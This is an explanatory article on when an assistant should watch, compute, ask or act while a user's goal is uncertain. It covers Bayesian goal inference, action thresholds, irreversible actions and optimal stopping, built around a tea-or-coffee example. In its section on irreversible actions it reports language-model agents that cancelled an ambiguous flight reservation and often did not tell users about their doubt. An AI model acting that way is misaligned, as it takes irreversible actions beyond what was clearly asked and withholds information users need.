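# Acting before the user's goal is known: how an assistant should trade thinking, watching and asking against acting

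## What does an assistant know, and not know, when it has to act?

An assistant, whether a person or a machine, often has to act for someone before it knows what they want. A robot arm that helps someone eat may have to start moving before it is clear which bite of food they want. A language-model agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps) may have to start editing files based on a one-line request. More watching, asking or computing would usually make the goal clearer, but all of these take time. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to work out when the assistant should stop gathering information and act.

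A small example illustrates most of the problem. A user in a kitchen wants either tea or coffee, each with probability 1/2 at the start, and an assistant is there to serve it. The assistant watches the user move about the kitchen. Each step the user takes suits the drink they want with probability 2/3 and the other drink with probability 1/3. The right drink is worth 10 to the user, the wrong one -5, and no drink 0. Each step of waiting subtracts c from that value, where c is 1 for a user in a hurry and 0.5 for a more patient one.

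### Inferring the goal

Goal inference means working out from a person's words or actions how probable each possible goal is. The assistant's current probabilities make up its belief. Bayes' rule states how a new observation should change them:

P(goal | step) ∝ P(step | goal) × P(goal)

The assistant multiplies the old probability of each goal by the probability that a user with that goal would have taken the step just seen, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the user first reaches towards the tea shelf, tea gets 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and coffee gets 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, which rescales to 0.667 for tea. The arithmetic is simpler in odds, because each step towards tea doubles the odds on tea and each step towards coffee halves them. Only the difference between the number of tea steps and coffee steps matters, so tea, coffee, tea gives the same probabilities as a single tea step.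 When tea leads by a net count of n observations, its probability is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1).

| Net observations for tea | Odds on tea | Belief in tea |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 0.889 |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 0.941 |

Each further net observation changes the belief less than the one before. The belief has converged when more evidence or computation would hardly change it, and here that happens slowly. The lead grows by an average of one every three steps, so the assistant needs between ten and eleven steps on average to see a lead of four in either direction. Even then, one in seventeen such leads points to the wrong drink.

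The figure of 2/3 comes from a model of the user, and everything the assistant infers depends on that model. The most common choice is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, user, who takes each available step with a probability proportional to exp(β × the value of that step for the goal). β measures how reliably the user picks good steps. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) applies the model to a robot that watches which task a person is walking towards. If β is 0, every movement is equally likely and watching reveals nothing, while if β is very large, the person almost always makes the best movement. In the kitchen, β times the difference in value between a good step and a bad one must be about 0.69 to give the 2 to 1 ratio. If β were twice as large, each step would count 4 to 1, and two net observations would give as much evidence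 as four do now.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) uses a simpler model, in which the user normally takes the intended action but with a small probability takes some other possible action at random. With only two actions to choose from, a slip rate of one in three reproduces the drinks example exactly. With more actions, the two models' predictions differ, because only a Boltzmann user makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

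Both models treat error as noise in single actions, but people also make bad plans. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a puzzle player who uses up a key to get closer to a gem and then cannot reach it. The player's goal is still fairly obvious to a human onlooker. The paper therefore models a user who searches for a plan with limited effort, carries out part of it, and plans again. This model inferred goals more accurately than a Boltzmann-style baseline, on both failed and successful attempts. However, no model of the user helps if the true goal is missing from the list of candidates.

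### Too little evidence or too little computation

A belief of 0.667 may fall short of convergence because the user has not yet revealed enough, or because the assistant has not finished processing what the user has revealed. In *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, Sezener (2018) calls the first kind of doubt empirical uncertainty and the second computational uncertainty, and illustrates them with a tennis robot preparing a shot. The robot can use its sensors to collect more data on the ball's position and speed, or it can use processor time to run its physics model further into the future with the data it has.

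In the kitchen, the assistant lacks evidence when the user has only filled the kettle. Tea and coffee both need hot water, so the step is equally probable under either goal and the belief stays at 0.5. It would stay there even if the user were perfectly rational or the assistant computed for an hour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes the same situation in a block-building task, where a robot watching a person place the first block learns nothing about which of two shapes will follow. The assistant needs more evidence, which it can get by watching longer or by asking.

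An assistant lacks computation when it has the observations but has not yet worked out what they imply about the user's goal. This hardly arises with two drinks. In richer settings, however, P(step | goal) takes a lot of computation, because to judge whether a step suits a goal, the assistant has to know how a person would pursue that goal, and it must do this for every goal on the list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that planning for every goal in advance is infeasible in all but the simplest domains. The exact belief is also impossible to compute in practice under their own model, so their algorithm approximates it. The algorithm keeps a limited set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, extends a plan only when the user's behaviour has gone past the end of it, and reweights every hypothesis as new observations arrive. The remedy for a lack of computation is more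 processing time or a better approximation, and the user need not do anything further.

*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013) describes a case in which only computation was missing. Protos, a medical decision program from the late 1980s, had to recommend whether to give a patient a dangerous ventilation treatment. It already had all the symptoms and was assumed to receive no more. As it computed, its upper and lower bounds on the probability of severe illness drew closer together. After 20 seconds, further computation was no longer worth the delay, so Protos stopped and recommended against the treatment. The complete calculation, run afterwards, supported the same choice. In a less urgent version of the case, Protos continued for 40 seconds, until the bounds showed that further computation could not change the recommendation.

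*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave four leading language models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning staff, to measure the two shortages separately. In one condition, the model received every relevant fact at the outset, so a bad plan could only come from poor modelling or solving. In the other, only a simulated human operator knew some of the facts, and the model could question the operator before planning. Depending on the model, between 5% and 28% of first plans were impossible to carry out when all the facts were supplied, compared with 58% to 98% when some were missing. On these tasks, then, the shortage of evidence caused most of the unworkable first plans. The models could have asked for every missing fact, so they failed partly because they didn't see what was missing.

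Extra computation is a poor substitute for missing information. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, deleted a necessary number from school mathematics problems and gave the problems to several models. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length, wrote about 3,200 tokens (word fragments) on the unanswerable versions and 1,200 on the intact ones, but pointed out the gap or asked for the missing number in only 16.5% of cases. GPT-4o, which had no such training, did so in 46.9% of cases and used about 200 tokens. The contrast between the two types of model is not clean, since the reasoning model o1 reached 55.7%. All of these models are now old, but more recent papers report a similar pattern. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes models that recognise a problem as under-specified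 and then go on reasoning to an unsupported answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that general-purpose reasoning agents asked users for fewer clarifications when set to a higher reasoning effort.

### Deadlines, prices and allowances

How long an assistant should keep thinking, watching or asking before it acts also depends on whether it faces a hard deadline, a penalty for each unit of time or a fixed allowance of computation. A delay that is sensible under one of these limits can be wasteful under another.

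*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines a fixed deadline as a time before which an action's value stays the same and after which the action achieves nothing. Suppose the tea or coffee drinker will leave the kitchen after four steps, and waiting until then loses nothing. The assistant should watch all four steps. If it then serves the more probable drink, tossing a coin when the steps are tied, it is right 74% of the time, for an expected value of 6.11.

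Under a fixed time penalty, the value of an action falls by c for every unit of delay, as it does when a taxi is waiting with the meter running. If c is 1, watching all four steps lowers the value of that plan by 4, to 2.11, which is less than the 2.5 the assistant would get by serving a drink at random straight away. If c is 0.5, the plan is worth 4.11, and waiting is again better. A constant c is a simplification, since no real loss goes on growing for ever, but it is reasonable for short delays and small losses.

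The assistant often does not know when the deadline will fall. An automatic mail sorter, for example, has to dispatch each letter before the next one arrives, and the gap between letters varies. *Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 2013) covers uncertain deadlines, fixed deadlines and steadily growing urgency, with emergency medicine as its main example. It measures time pressure by the expected cost of delayed action, which is the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action later, given the same evidence. For one step in the kitchen, this is c. The measure leaves out anything the assistant might learn during the delay, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to wait.

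A compute allowance limits the number of operations or observations instead of the time on the clock. An assistant can reach one limit without reaching the other, and *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception* treats them as different pressures, with a time limit of 750 or 500 milliseconds for each decision and an information limit of 30 observed features for all the targets together. If an allowance covers only one decision, the assistant may as well use all of it, because whatever is left over is lost. If it has to cover many decisions, each observation used on the present user leaves one fewer for the next. The agent in *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* is in this second position. It has a fixed number of time steps, and at each point it either observes again or commits to a decision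 and moves on.

### The value of information

Whether any of these costs is worth paying depends on what the assistant stands to gain. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. At the start, serving either drink has an expected value of

1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × (-5) = 2.5

which beats serving nothing. An assistant that knew the goal would always serve the right drink and get 10. Perfect information is therefore worth 10 - 2.5 = 7.5. Nothing the assistant could observe or ask at the start can be worth more than this, so a plan to watch for eight steps at a price of 1 is worse than guessing, however informative the steps turn out to be.

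By that definition, a fact has no value if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the fact turned out to be. This is easy to overlook when the fact concerns something important. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, a factory blends candy, and the agent's records give outdated prices for two ingredients, glucose syrup and maltose. The true price of either one lowers the profit the factory can make, but only the maltose price changes which blend is best. An agent that asks about the syrup price learns why profits are down, then makes the same blend it would have made anyway.

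### Partially observable decision problems and assistance games

The standard mathematical form for such choices is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of partly hidden states, actions that earn rewards and may change the state, and observations that give some information about what is hidden. In the kitchen, the user's goal is hidden, and the actions are to serve tea, serve coffee or wait, where waiting earns -c and brings one more observation. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) uses the same form for robots that share control with a person. A solution assigns an action to every possible belief, taking into account both the action's immediate reward and what it may reveal. With two drinks, the belief reduces to one whole number, the lead of tea steps over coffee steps, and the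 problem is easy. With many goals and long tasks, there are generally too many possible beliefs to find an exact solution.

An assistance game adds the user as a second player. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward is. A robot that infers that the human wants coffee should help the human get some, but, they write, "we don't want the robot to want coffee". Because both players gain when the robot understands the goal, the human has a reason to teach. For example, a tea drinker who can fill the kettle and take out a teabag in either order does better to take out the teabag first, so that the assistant learns which drink to prepare. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of strategies needs to depend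 only on the robot's belief and the current state of the world, and that the game reduces to a POMDP, which may still be very hard to solve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues take a more practical approach. They fix a model of how the user behaves, then look for the assistant's best response. Real users will not match such a model exactly, so in their experiments the assistant's model of the user deliberately differs from the simulated user it has to help.

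## How sure must an assistant be before it acts?

How sure an assistant must be before it acts depends on how much the user gains from the right action and loses from the wrong one. Suppose an assistant believes, with probability 0.667, that the user wants tea. That is probably enough to pour a cup, since the user can leave an unwanted one on the counter, but not enough to throw away the last of the coffee. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) showed how to calculate the required probability for programs that offer help unprompted.

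### The action threshold

Horvitz considers one possible goal and one possible action. The user either has the goal or does not, and the assistant either acts or does not, which makes four outcomes. Suppose the kitchen has no coffee, so that the only question is whether the user wants tea at all. The drinks example then gives these values:

| | User wants tea | User does not want tea |
|---|---|---|
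| Serve tea | 10 | -5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants tea, serving it has an expected value of 10p - 5(1 - p), or 15p - 5, and doing nothing has an expected value of 0. On a graph with p along the bottom, the line for serving climbs from -5 to 10, the line for doing nothing stays flat at 0, and they cross at p = 1/3. This crossing point, which Horvitz calls p*, is the action threshold. Acting has the higher expected value only when p is above it.

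The general formula needs only two numbers. Let B be the gain from acting rightly, which is the value of acting minus the value of not acting when the user has the goal. Let L be the loss from acting wrongly, which is the value of not acting minus the value of acting when the user does not have it. Acting is better when pB is greater than (1 - p)L, so

p* = L / (L + B)

Here L is 5 and B is 10, so the threshold is 5/15, or 1/3. The threshold is 1/2 only when L and B are equal. An assistant that starts at a probability of 1/2 is already above 1/3, so if its only alternative is never to serve tea, it should serve some before it has seen anything.

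Both numbers change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating hard on something else, which raises L and therefore p*. A larger screen lowers L and p*, because a window that opens by mistake is less likely to cover the user's work.

Pauker and Kassirer long ago proposed the same formula for deciding whether to treat a patient when no further test is available. Research on tuberculosis shows how hard it can be to settle on L and B. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023), a review of the evidence, found that calculated thresholds were around 2% to 3%, because untreated tuberculosis is so dangerous. Most clinicians, however, said they would not treat a patient whose probability of disease was below 20% to 50%. In a Rwandan study, 28 health professionals put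 the threshold at 52.5%, as if treating a healthy patient were slightly worse than leaving a sick one untreated. The threshold calculated from their own estimates of the harms and benefits was 2.8%, or 11.9% with cost and regret included. Doctors may regret harm they cause more than harm they fail to prevent, which may explain part of the gap, but much of it remains. A designer who asks people for a threshold may therefore get a very different answer from one who calculates it from their estimates of harm and benefit.

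### Irreversible actions

If serving the wrong drink carries a penalty of 50 because nobody can undo it, p* rises to 50/60, or 0.833. Each observation is as informative as before, but the assistant needs more of them. Starting from even odds, two net observations for tea raise the belief in tea to 0.8, which is no longer enough, so the assistant needs a third, which raises it to 0.889.

Language-model agents increasingly take actions of this kind. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) contrasts a chatbot's wrong answer, which the user can read and discard, with a deleted record, a sent message or a completed payment. An early wrong action can also limit which corrections are possible later, so L should include its consequences for the rest of the task.

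In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents hold back from irreversible actions when they have good reason for doubt. In one task, the user wants a flight cancelled and gives only the passenger's name, Sophia Silva. The agent's search tool returns one reservation but reports that two match. Both fit the request equally well, so the one shown has about a 1/2 chance of being the right one. On tasks like this, 36 earlier agents went ahead with the action in 54% of runs. When the search listed both records, the figure fell to 20%, although the count and the list give the same reason to doubt. An agent that consistently compared its belief with a threshold would have treated the two cases alike. Three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, always looked up the second record and then never went ahead with the action.

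An undo option should lower L and therefore p*. When Zhao and colleagues made the action reversible for 13 of the earlier agents, those that had held back acted more often. But of the 12 agents that acted after seeing only a count, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A user who is never told about the second reservation has no reason to reverse the cancellation, so the undo option does little to reduce the loss.

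The way language models are scored may encourage them to act on weak evidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the threshold formula to test questions. If a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, a penalty of t/(1 - t) for a wrong answer makes it worth answering only when the probability of being right exceeds t. A penalty of 9, for example, sets the threshold at 0.9. Most of the popular benchmarks the paper examined deduct nothing for a wrong answer, so L is 0, p* is 0, and guessing never scores worse than "I don't know". Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian find the same incentive in tests of agents. They cite earlier work showing that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

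### Asking as a third option

An assistant can also ask the user, which Horvitz adds to the graph as a third line. Suppose asking subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome and the user answers truthfully. If the user wants tea, the assistant serves it and asking is worth 10 - 1 = 9. If not, the assistant serves nothing and asking is worth -1. The expected value of asking is therefore 10p - 1, which is better than doing nothing when p is above 0.1 and better than serving tea straight away when p is below 0.8.

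There are now two thresholds instead of one. If asking a question lowers the payoff by q, the assistant should ask when its confidence is between q/B and 1 - q/L, and act without asking when its confidence is higher.

| | Wrong tea costs 5 | Wrong tea costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Without a question: act above | 0.333 | 0.833 |
| With a question: do nothing below | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| With a question: act above | 0.8 | 0.98 |

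The larger loss doesn't change the lower threshold, because an assistant that asks first never serves unwanted tea. But it raises the upper threshold so far that, from an even start, the assistant would need a lead of six tea steps to act without asking. With these payoffs, asking isn't worthwhile at any belief once q, the penalty for asking, exceeds LB/(L + B), which is 3.33 for the ordinary loss and 8.33 for the irreversible one.

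*Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same upper threshold for language-model agents that can hand a decision back to a person, with q as the cost of the person's time and L as the cost of an error. Medicine again has a close parallel, with a test in place of the question. A doctor should test only if the result could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. De Rooij and colleagues add that even then, a costly or harmful test may not be worthwhile.

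People seem to weigh the same two things. In the experiments of *Act or Clarify?* (2026), their choice between acting and asking a clarifying question depended on how uncertain they were and how much they stood to lose with each option, and the effect of each factor depended on the other. A model based on expected regret, which is how much worse a choice is expected to turn out than the best choice in hindsight, matched their behaviour better than models that left out either factor. Language models can get this trade-off wrong. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), models consulted an expert even though the stated penalties meant that doing so would lower their score.

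### LookOut

Horvitz's group built these thresholds into LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. It then did nothing, asked, or acted, depending on where that probability fell. The estimate came from a linear support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples to separate two classes of text. It was first trained on about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that did not. Few inboxes have such an even mix, so a classifier trained this way may overestimate how often the user wants help unless its designers correct for the difference. After the initial training, LookOut kept learning from the user, and saved a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it.

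If LookOut went ahead, it searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. When it could not work out the day, it showed the whole week instead. Horvitz's principle was that an uncertain program should do less but do it correctly. In the formula, a week view has a smaller B than a filled-in appointment, because the user still has to pick the day. But its L is much smaller, because there is no wrong appointment to find and delete. It can therefore be worth offering at a lower probability.

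Other features made LookOut's interruptions less disruptive. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready for scheduling help when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If the user ignored its question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely the user was to want help, then apologised and disappeared. Users could set the two thresholds directly, or enter their own values for the outcomes and have LookOut calculate the thresholds.

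Twenty years later, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested a similar program in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* They gave people a meeting detector that highlighted requests in emails, and fixed its accuracy at 50%. Over 20 emails, one version raised eight false alarms and missed two requests, while the other raised two false alarms and missed eight. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the 325 participants included in the analysis rated the version with fewer false alarms about 13 percentage points less accurate, on average, and were less willing to use it. The researchers suggest this is because a user can ignore a false highlight, but has to enter the meeting by hand after a missed request. If so, L would be small compared with B, and the right threshold would be low. However, the study does not test this explanation, because it did not vary how hard it was to recover from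 errors.

### When the value of acting falls with delay

The payoffs so far have been fixed, but Horvitz and Rutledge let them change over time. Suppose the user has a train to catch, and after a short delay the right tea is worth only 5 instead of 10, while serving unwanted tea still loses 5. This lowers B to 5 and raises p* from 1/3 to 1/2. As the delay grows, the assistant must therefore be more certain before it serves tea.

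The rise in p* is consistent with the rule that urgency favours early action, because both result from the same loss of value. At any given moment, p* compares acting then with never acting, while a stopping rule compares acting now with acting later. If an assistant's belief that the user wants tea is 0.667, serving now is worth 15 × 0.667 - 5 = 5. Serving after the delay with the same belief is worth only 1.67, even though 0.667 is still above the new threshold. Waiting would be a mistake even if it were certain to reveal the user's goal. The assistant would then serve tea only when the user wanted it, for an expected value of 0.667 × 5 = 3.33, which is still less than 5.

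Horvitz and Rutledge's medical program, Protos, behaved this way on a cardiac case. A patient had very low blood pressure and a racing heart, caused by either heart failure or a dangerous shortage of blood volume. Heart failure is treated by removing fluid from the body and low blood volume by adding it, and the wrong treatment could kill. With the standard estimate of the harm from delay, Protos computed for 115 seconds, until its lower bound on the probability of heart failure had passed p*, and recommended treatment for heart failure. In a second run, the patient's blood pressure was lower, and the value of treating heart failure decayed eight times as fast. Protos made the same recommendation after 30 seconds, before its lower bound had reached p*, because more computation was no longer worth the delay.

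Horvitz and Rutledge also saw cases in which faster decay made Protos compute for longer, because p* moved with the narrowing bounds and stayed between them, so the decision remained open.

Time pressure can also lower p*. In his later paper, Horvitz notes that a rushed user may suffer more from going without help. If having no tea is worth −5 to a thirsty user and the right tea is still worth 10, B becomes 15 and p* falls to 1/4. p* rises or falls depending on which of the four outcomes loses value.

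### What a single threshold leaves out

The formula takes the probability as given, so an assistant that overestimates it acts too early. *Act or Escalate?* shows that a constant bias shifts the effective threshold by exactly the size of the bias. In the kitchen, an assistant that overstates every probability by 0.1 serves tea without asking once the true probability reaches 0.7 instead of 0.8. At 0.7, it loses 0.5 compared with asking. With the irreversible loss, it acts at 0.88 instead of 0.98 and loses 5, ten times as much from the same error. Irreversible actions therefore need better probability estimates as well as a higher threshold.

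Language models seem to compare something like a probability with something like a threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four older models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. The models tended to abstain when their confidence fell below an implicit cut-off. When the researchers altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, to raise its confidence, it abstained less often. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) inferred the cost ratios implied by models' emergency referrals. These ratios rose and fell with the ones given in the prompt, and the corresponding thresholds reproduced most of the models' choices.

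It is harder to ensure that an assistant's probabilities are accurate than to set a good threshold. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate component to estimate whether answers from a small model, Qwen3-14B, were correct. On new questions from the trivia set used to develop it, the system answered 30.9%, compared with 20.2% for a simpler filter, and its error rate was 14.5% rather than 23.0%. On a second set of questions, the same component with the same thresholds scored worse than a system that never answered.

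A threshold for one goal also cannot choose between goals. Once coffee is back in the kitchen, a user might want tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4. Both probabilities are above the threshold p* of 1/3, so serving either drink is better than serving nothing, but the thresholds do not determine which to serve. In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) extend Horvitz's graph to any number of actions by drawing a line for each and choosing the action whose line is highest at the current probability. They also warn against a fixed threshold on the probability that the user needs help, because a poor suggestion may not be worth making even when the need is almost certain. The lines are straight because the graph assumes that the values of the outcomes do not vary with the probability. *The threshold model revisited* relaxes this assumption, in which case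 the lines can bend and cross more than once.

Tang, Cao and colleagues treat permission as a condition an action must meet before the assistant compares expected values. Otherwise, a large enough benefit would justify spending a user's money without consent. If the assistant is unsure whether it has permission, it may ask, but it may not infer permission from the user's behaviour.

The formula's largest omission is that an assistant can do nothing now and still act later. The formula gives waiting a value of 0, as if the chance to serve tea were gone for good. An assistant that waits can usually keep watching, so the value of waiting should include whatever it might do with what it learns. At a belief of exactly 1/3, serving tea and never serving it are both worth 0, but watching for one more step may be worth more than either.

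## When is another moment of watching or thinking worth its cost?

The value of waiting depends on what the assistant will do next, which may be to wait again. A stopping rule covers all these choices together because it specifies, for each belief, whether to keep waiting or act. In the drinks example, finding the best stopping rule takes only a little arithmetic.

### The cost of thinking

Classical decision theory describes what an agent should choose, but leaves out the effort of working it out. The statistician I. J. Good used the name Type I rationality for reasoning that follows the theory however much effort it takes, and Type II rationality for behaviour that takes that effort into account. In 1968 he proposed that chess programs should weigh the effort of reasoning when choosing which lines of play to examine. That year, J. E. Matheson independently suggested valuing a calculation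 like a piece of information, by how much it improves the decision that follows.

Horvitz, in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), applied the idea to programs that advise doctors. He split the net value of a computation into the value of a better result and the harm caused by the delay. While a program refines the probability of a lung condition, the patient is gasping for breath, so at some point another second of computation does more harm than good. Urgency can also change which method is best. A rough method that improves quickly at first may beat a more accurate but slower one, and in an emergency a stored default rule may beat both.

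Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then treated each computation as an action with its own possible results, and used this method to control a program that plays Othello. Deciding which computations to do and when to stop is called metareasoning. Its basic quantity is the value of computation, which is how much one more computation is expected to improve a decision, minus the cost of doing it.

Another moment of watching or thinking never has negative value before its cost is subtracted, because an agent that learns nothing useful can still do what it would have done anyway. In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler calls it Bayesian lore that nobody should turn down free information, and that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. So the only reason to act before the belief has converged is the cost of delay.

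### The best stopping rule

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, set this out as a formal decision problem. The state is the list of results so far. In each state, the agent can perform another computation, which costs c and adds a result to the list, or it can stop and take the action that currently looks best. The value of a state is the larger of the two amounts:

V(state) = max { value of the best action now, expected V(next state) - c }

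The formula applies whether a result comes from computation or from observing the world. It covers both simulated moves in a game and physical samples from a batch of goods, so it also fits an assistant that watches a user.

In the kitchen, only one drink's lead over the other matters. If the leading drink has probability p, serving it is worth 15p - 5. Waiting for a larger lead makes the assistant right more often but also slower.

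| Serve when the lead reaches | Chance of the right drink | Value of serving | Average steps | Net value at c = 1 | Net value at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 7 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 8.33 | 7 | 1.33 | 4.83 |

The average number of steps needed to reach a lead of two can be found by taking the steps in pairs. Starting from a tie, the next two steps agree with probability 5/9, which gives a lead of two, and cancel out with probability 4/9, which restores the tie. The assistant therefore needs 9/5 pairs on average, or 3.6 steps.

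For the user in a hurry, the assistant should serve after one step, for a value of 4. For the more patient user, it should wait for a lead of two, for a value of 5.2. Always watching four steps is worth only 4.11 to the patient user. Waiting for a lead of two takes fewer steps on average and serves the right drink more often, 80% of the time instead of 74%, because the assistant stops early when the evidence is clear and keeps watching when it is mixed.

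This rule has the form of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. Wald's test compares two hypotheses by taking one observation at a time until the odds between them reach an upper or a lower limit. For the patient user, the limits are 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. Wald based his limits on the error rates the tester would accept, whereas here they follow from the payoffs and c. The rule requires far fewer steps than fixing the number in advance, which would take seven steps to be right at least 80% of the time, since five or six give only 79%.

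### Looking only one step ahead

Few problems are small enough to solve this way, so designers often use a myopic rule, under which the assistant continues only if the next observation or computation, taken alone, is worth more than c. In the kitchen, this rule gives the right answer at the start, because one step raises the value of serving from 2.5 to 5.

Suppose that step favours tea. With probability 5/9 the next step also favours tea, and serving tea is then worth 7. With probability 4/9 it favours coffee, the belief returns to 0.5, and either drink is worth 2.5. On average, serving after one more step is worth

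5/9 × 7 + 4/9 × 2.5 = 5

which is exactly what serving tea is worth already. Whatever the next step turns out to be, tea will still be at least as good a choice as coffee. One more observation cannot change the decision, so the myopic rule stops here however small c is. For the patient user it earns 4.5 instead of 5.2.

Two more steps can change the decision, because two coffee steps in a row would put coffee ahead. If the assistant commits to both steps, the expected value of serving rises by 1.11 to 6.11, or 5.11 after subtracting 1 for the two steps. Stopping as soon as tea leads by two raises the net value to 5.39. The best rule, which keeps watching through any number of ties, is worth 5.7 from this point, compared with 5 for serving tea at once.

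The myopic rule can do even worse when mistakes carry a large penalty. If the penalty for the wrong drink is 50 instead of 5, the assistant should not serve anything until its belief exceeds 0.833. One step raises the belief only to 0.667, so an assistant following the myopic rule stops at the start and serves nothing, for a value of 0. At c = 0.5, it could get a value of 1.18 by waiting for a lead of four.

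Hay and colleagues prove that wherever the myopic rule continues, the best rule continues too, so a myopic assistant may stop too early but never too late. They also simulated a choice among 25 options with unknown success rates. The myopic rule soon reached a point where no single sample could change its choice, and after that a lower penalty per sample helped it little. A "blinkered" rule, which considers any number of further samples but only of one option at a time, did much better. That rule assumes that each sample gives information about only one option, which is false in the kitchen because every step is evidence for one drink and against the other.

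Looking only one step ahead can also lead an agent to make the wrong observation first. Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* describes a robot facing a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. The robot gains 2 by climbing down a staircase and 1 by jumping over a hole, but a mistake would destroy it, so it walks away unless it is certain what the gap is. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because a yes would mean the gap is a staircase. If it has time for two, it should start by dropping an object and listening for it to land. This test can never identify the gap by itself, so a rule that looks only one step ahead would give it no value. But starting with it raises the robot's expected gain from 1/3 to 5/12, because the robot can use the result to choose its second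 test.

### How long the waiting can last

Hay and colleagues prove that the best rule's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. In the kitchen, perfect information is worth 7.5, so at c = 0.5 a rule that watched for more than 7.5/0.5 = 15 steps on average would do worse than serving at once. The best rule averages only 3.6 steps, so the limit is loose, but an assistant can calculate it without solving the stopping problem.

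The actual number of steps has no limit, because the lead never reaches two if the user keeps alternating between tea steps and coffee steps. Each pair of steps cancels out with probability 4/9, so the two counts are still tied after ten steps for 1.7% of users, and after 16 steps for about one in 660. By then the assistant has spent 8 on watching, more than the 7.5 that perfect information was worth at the start. It should still keep watching, because it can't recover the 8 and it faces the same decision as at the beginning. Hay and colleagues use an example with the same 2 to 1 odds to refute the intuitive idea that a rational agent never spends more on a decision than the decision is worth.

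Some other problems do have a firm limit on the number of steps. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, an agent compares an option whose success rate it knows with one whose rate could be anything from 0 to 1. Each trial shifts the estimated rate less than the one before, so trials steadily lose value. If a success adds 1 to the agent's utility and each trial subtracts 0.01, the best rule never runs more than 22 trials. The proof uses the fact that stopping is best once the myopic rule would stop in every state the agent could still reach. The kitchen example never reaches that point, because a tie can always come back, and from a tie even the myopic rule continues.

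### Reducing uncertainty and deciding better

Many algorithms choose what to observe or compute next by how much it should reduce their uncertainty. In *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026), Tuisov proves that for one kind of task, this expected reduction equals the one-step value of computation, which is how much one more step should improve the decision, before subtracting the time and resources it uses. In this kind of task, the agent reports a probability for each possibility, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. For other tasks, the two measures can differ by any factor.

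In the drinks example, two observations that reduce uncertainty by similar amounts differ in value. The first step the assistant observes reduces its uncertainty about the goal by 0.082 bits on average and is worth 2.5. The next step reduces it by 0.073 bits but is worth nothing by itself, because it cannot change which drink the assistant serves.

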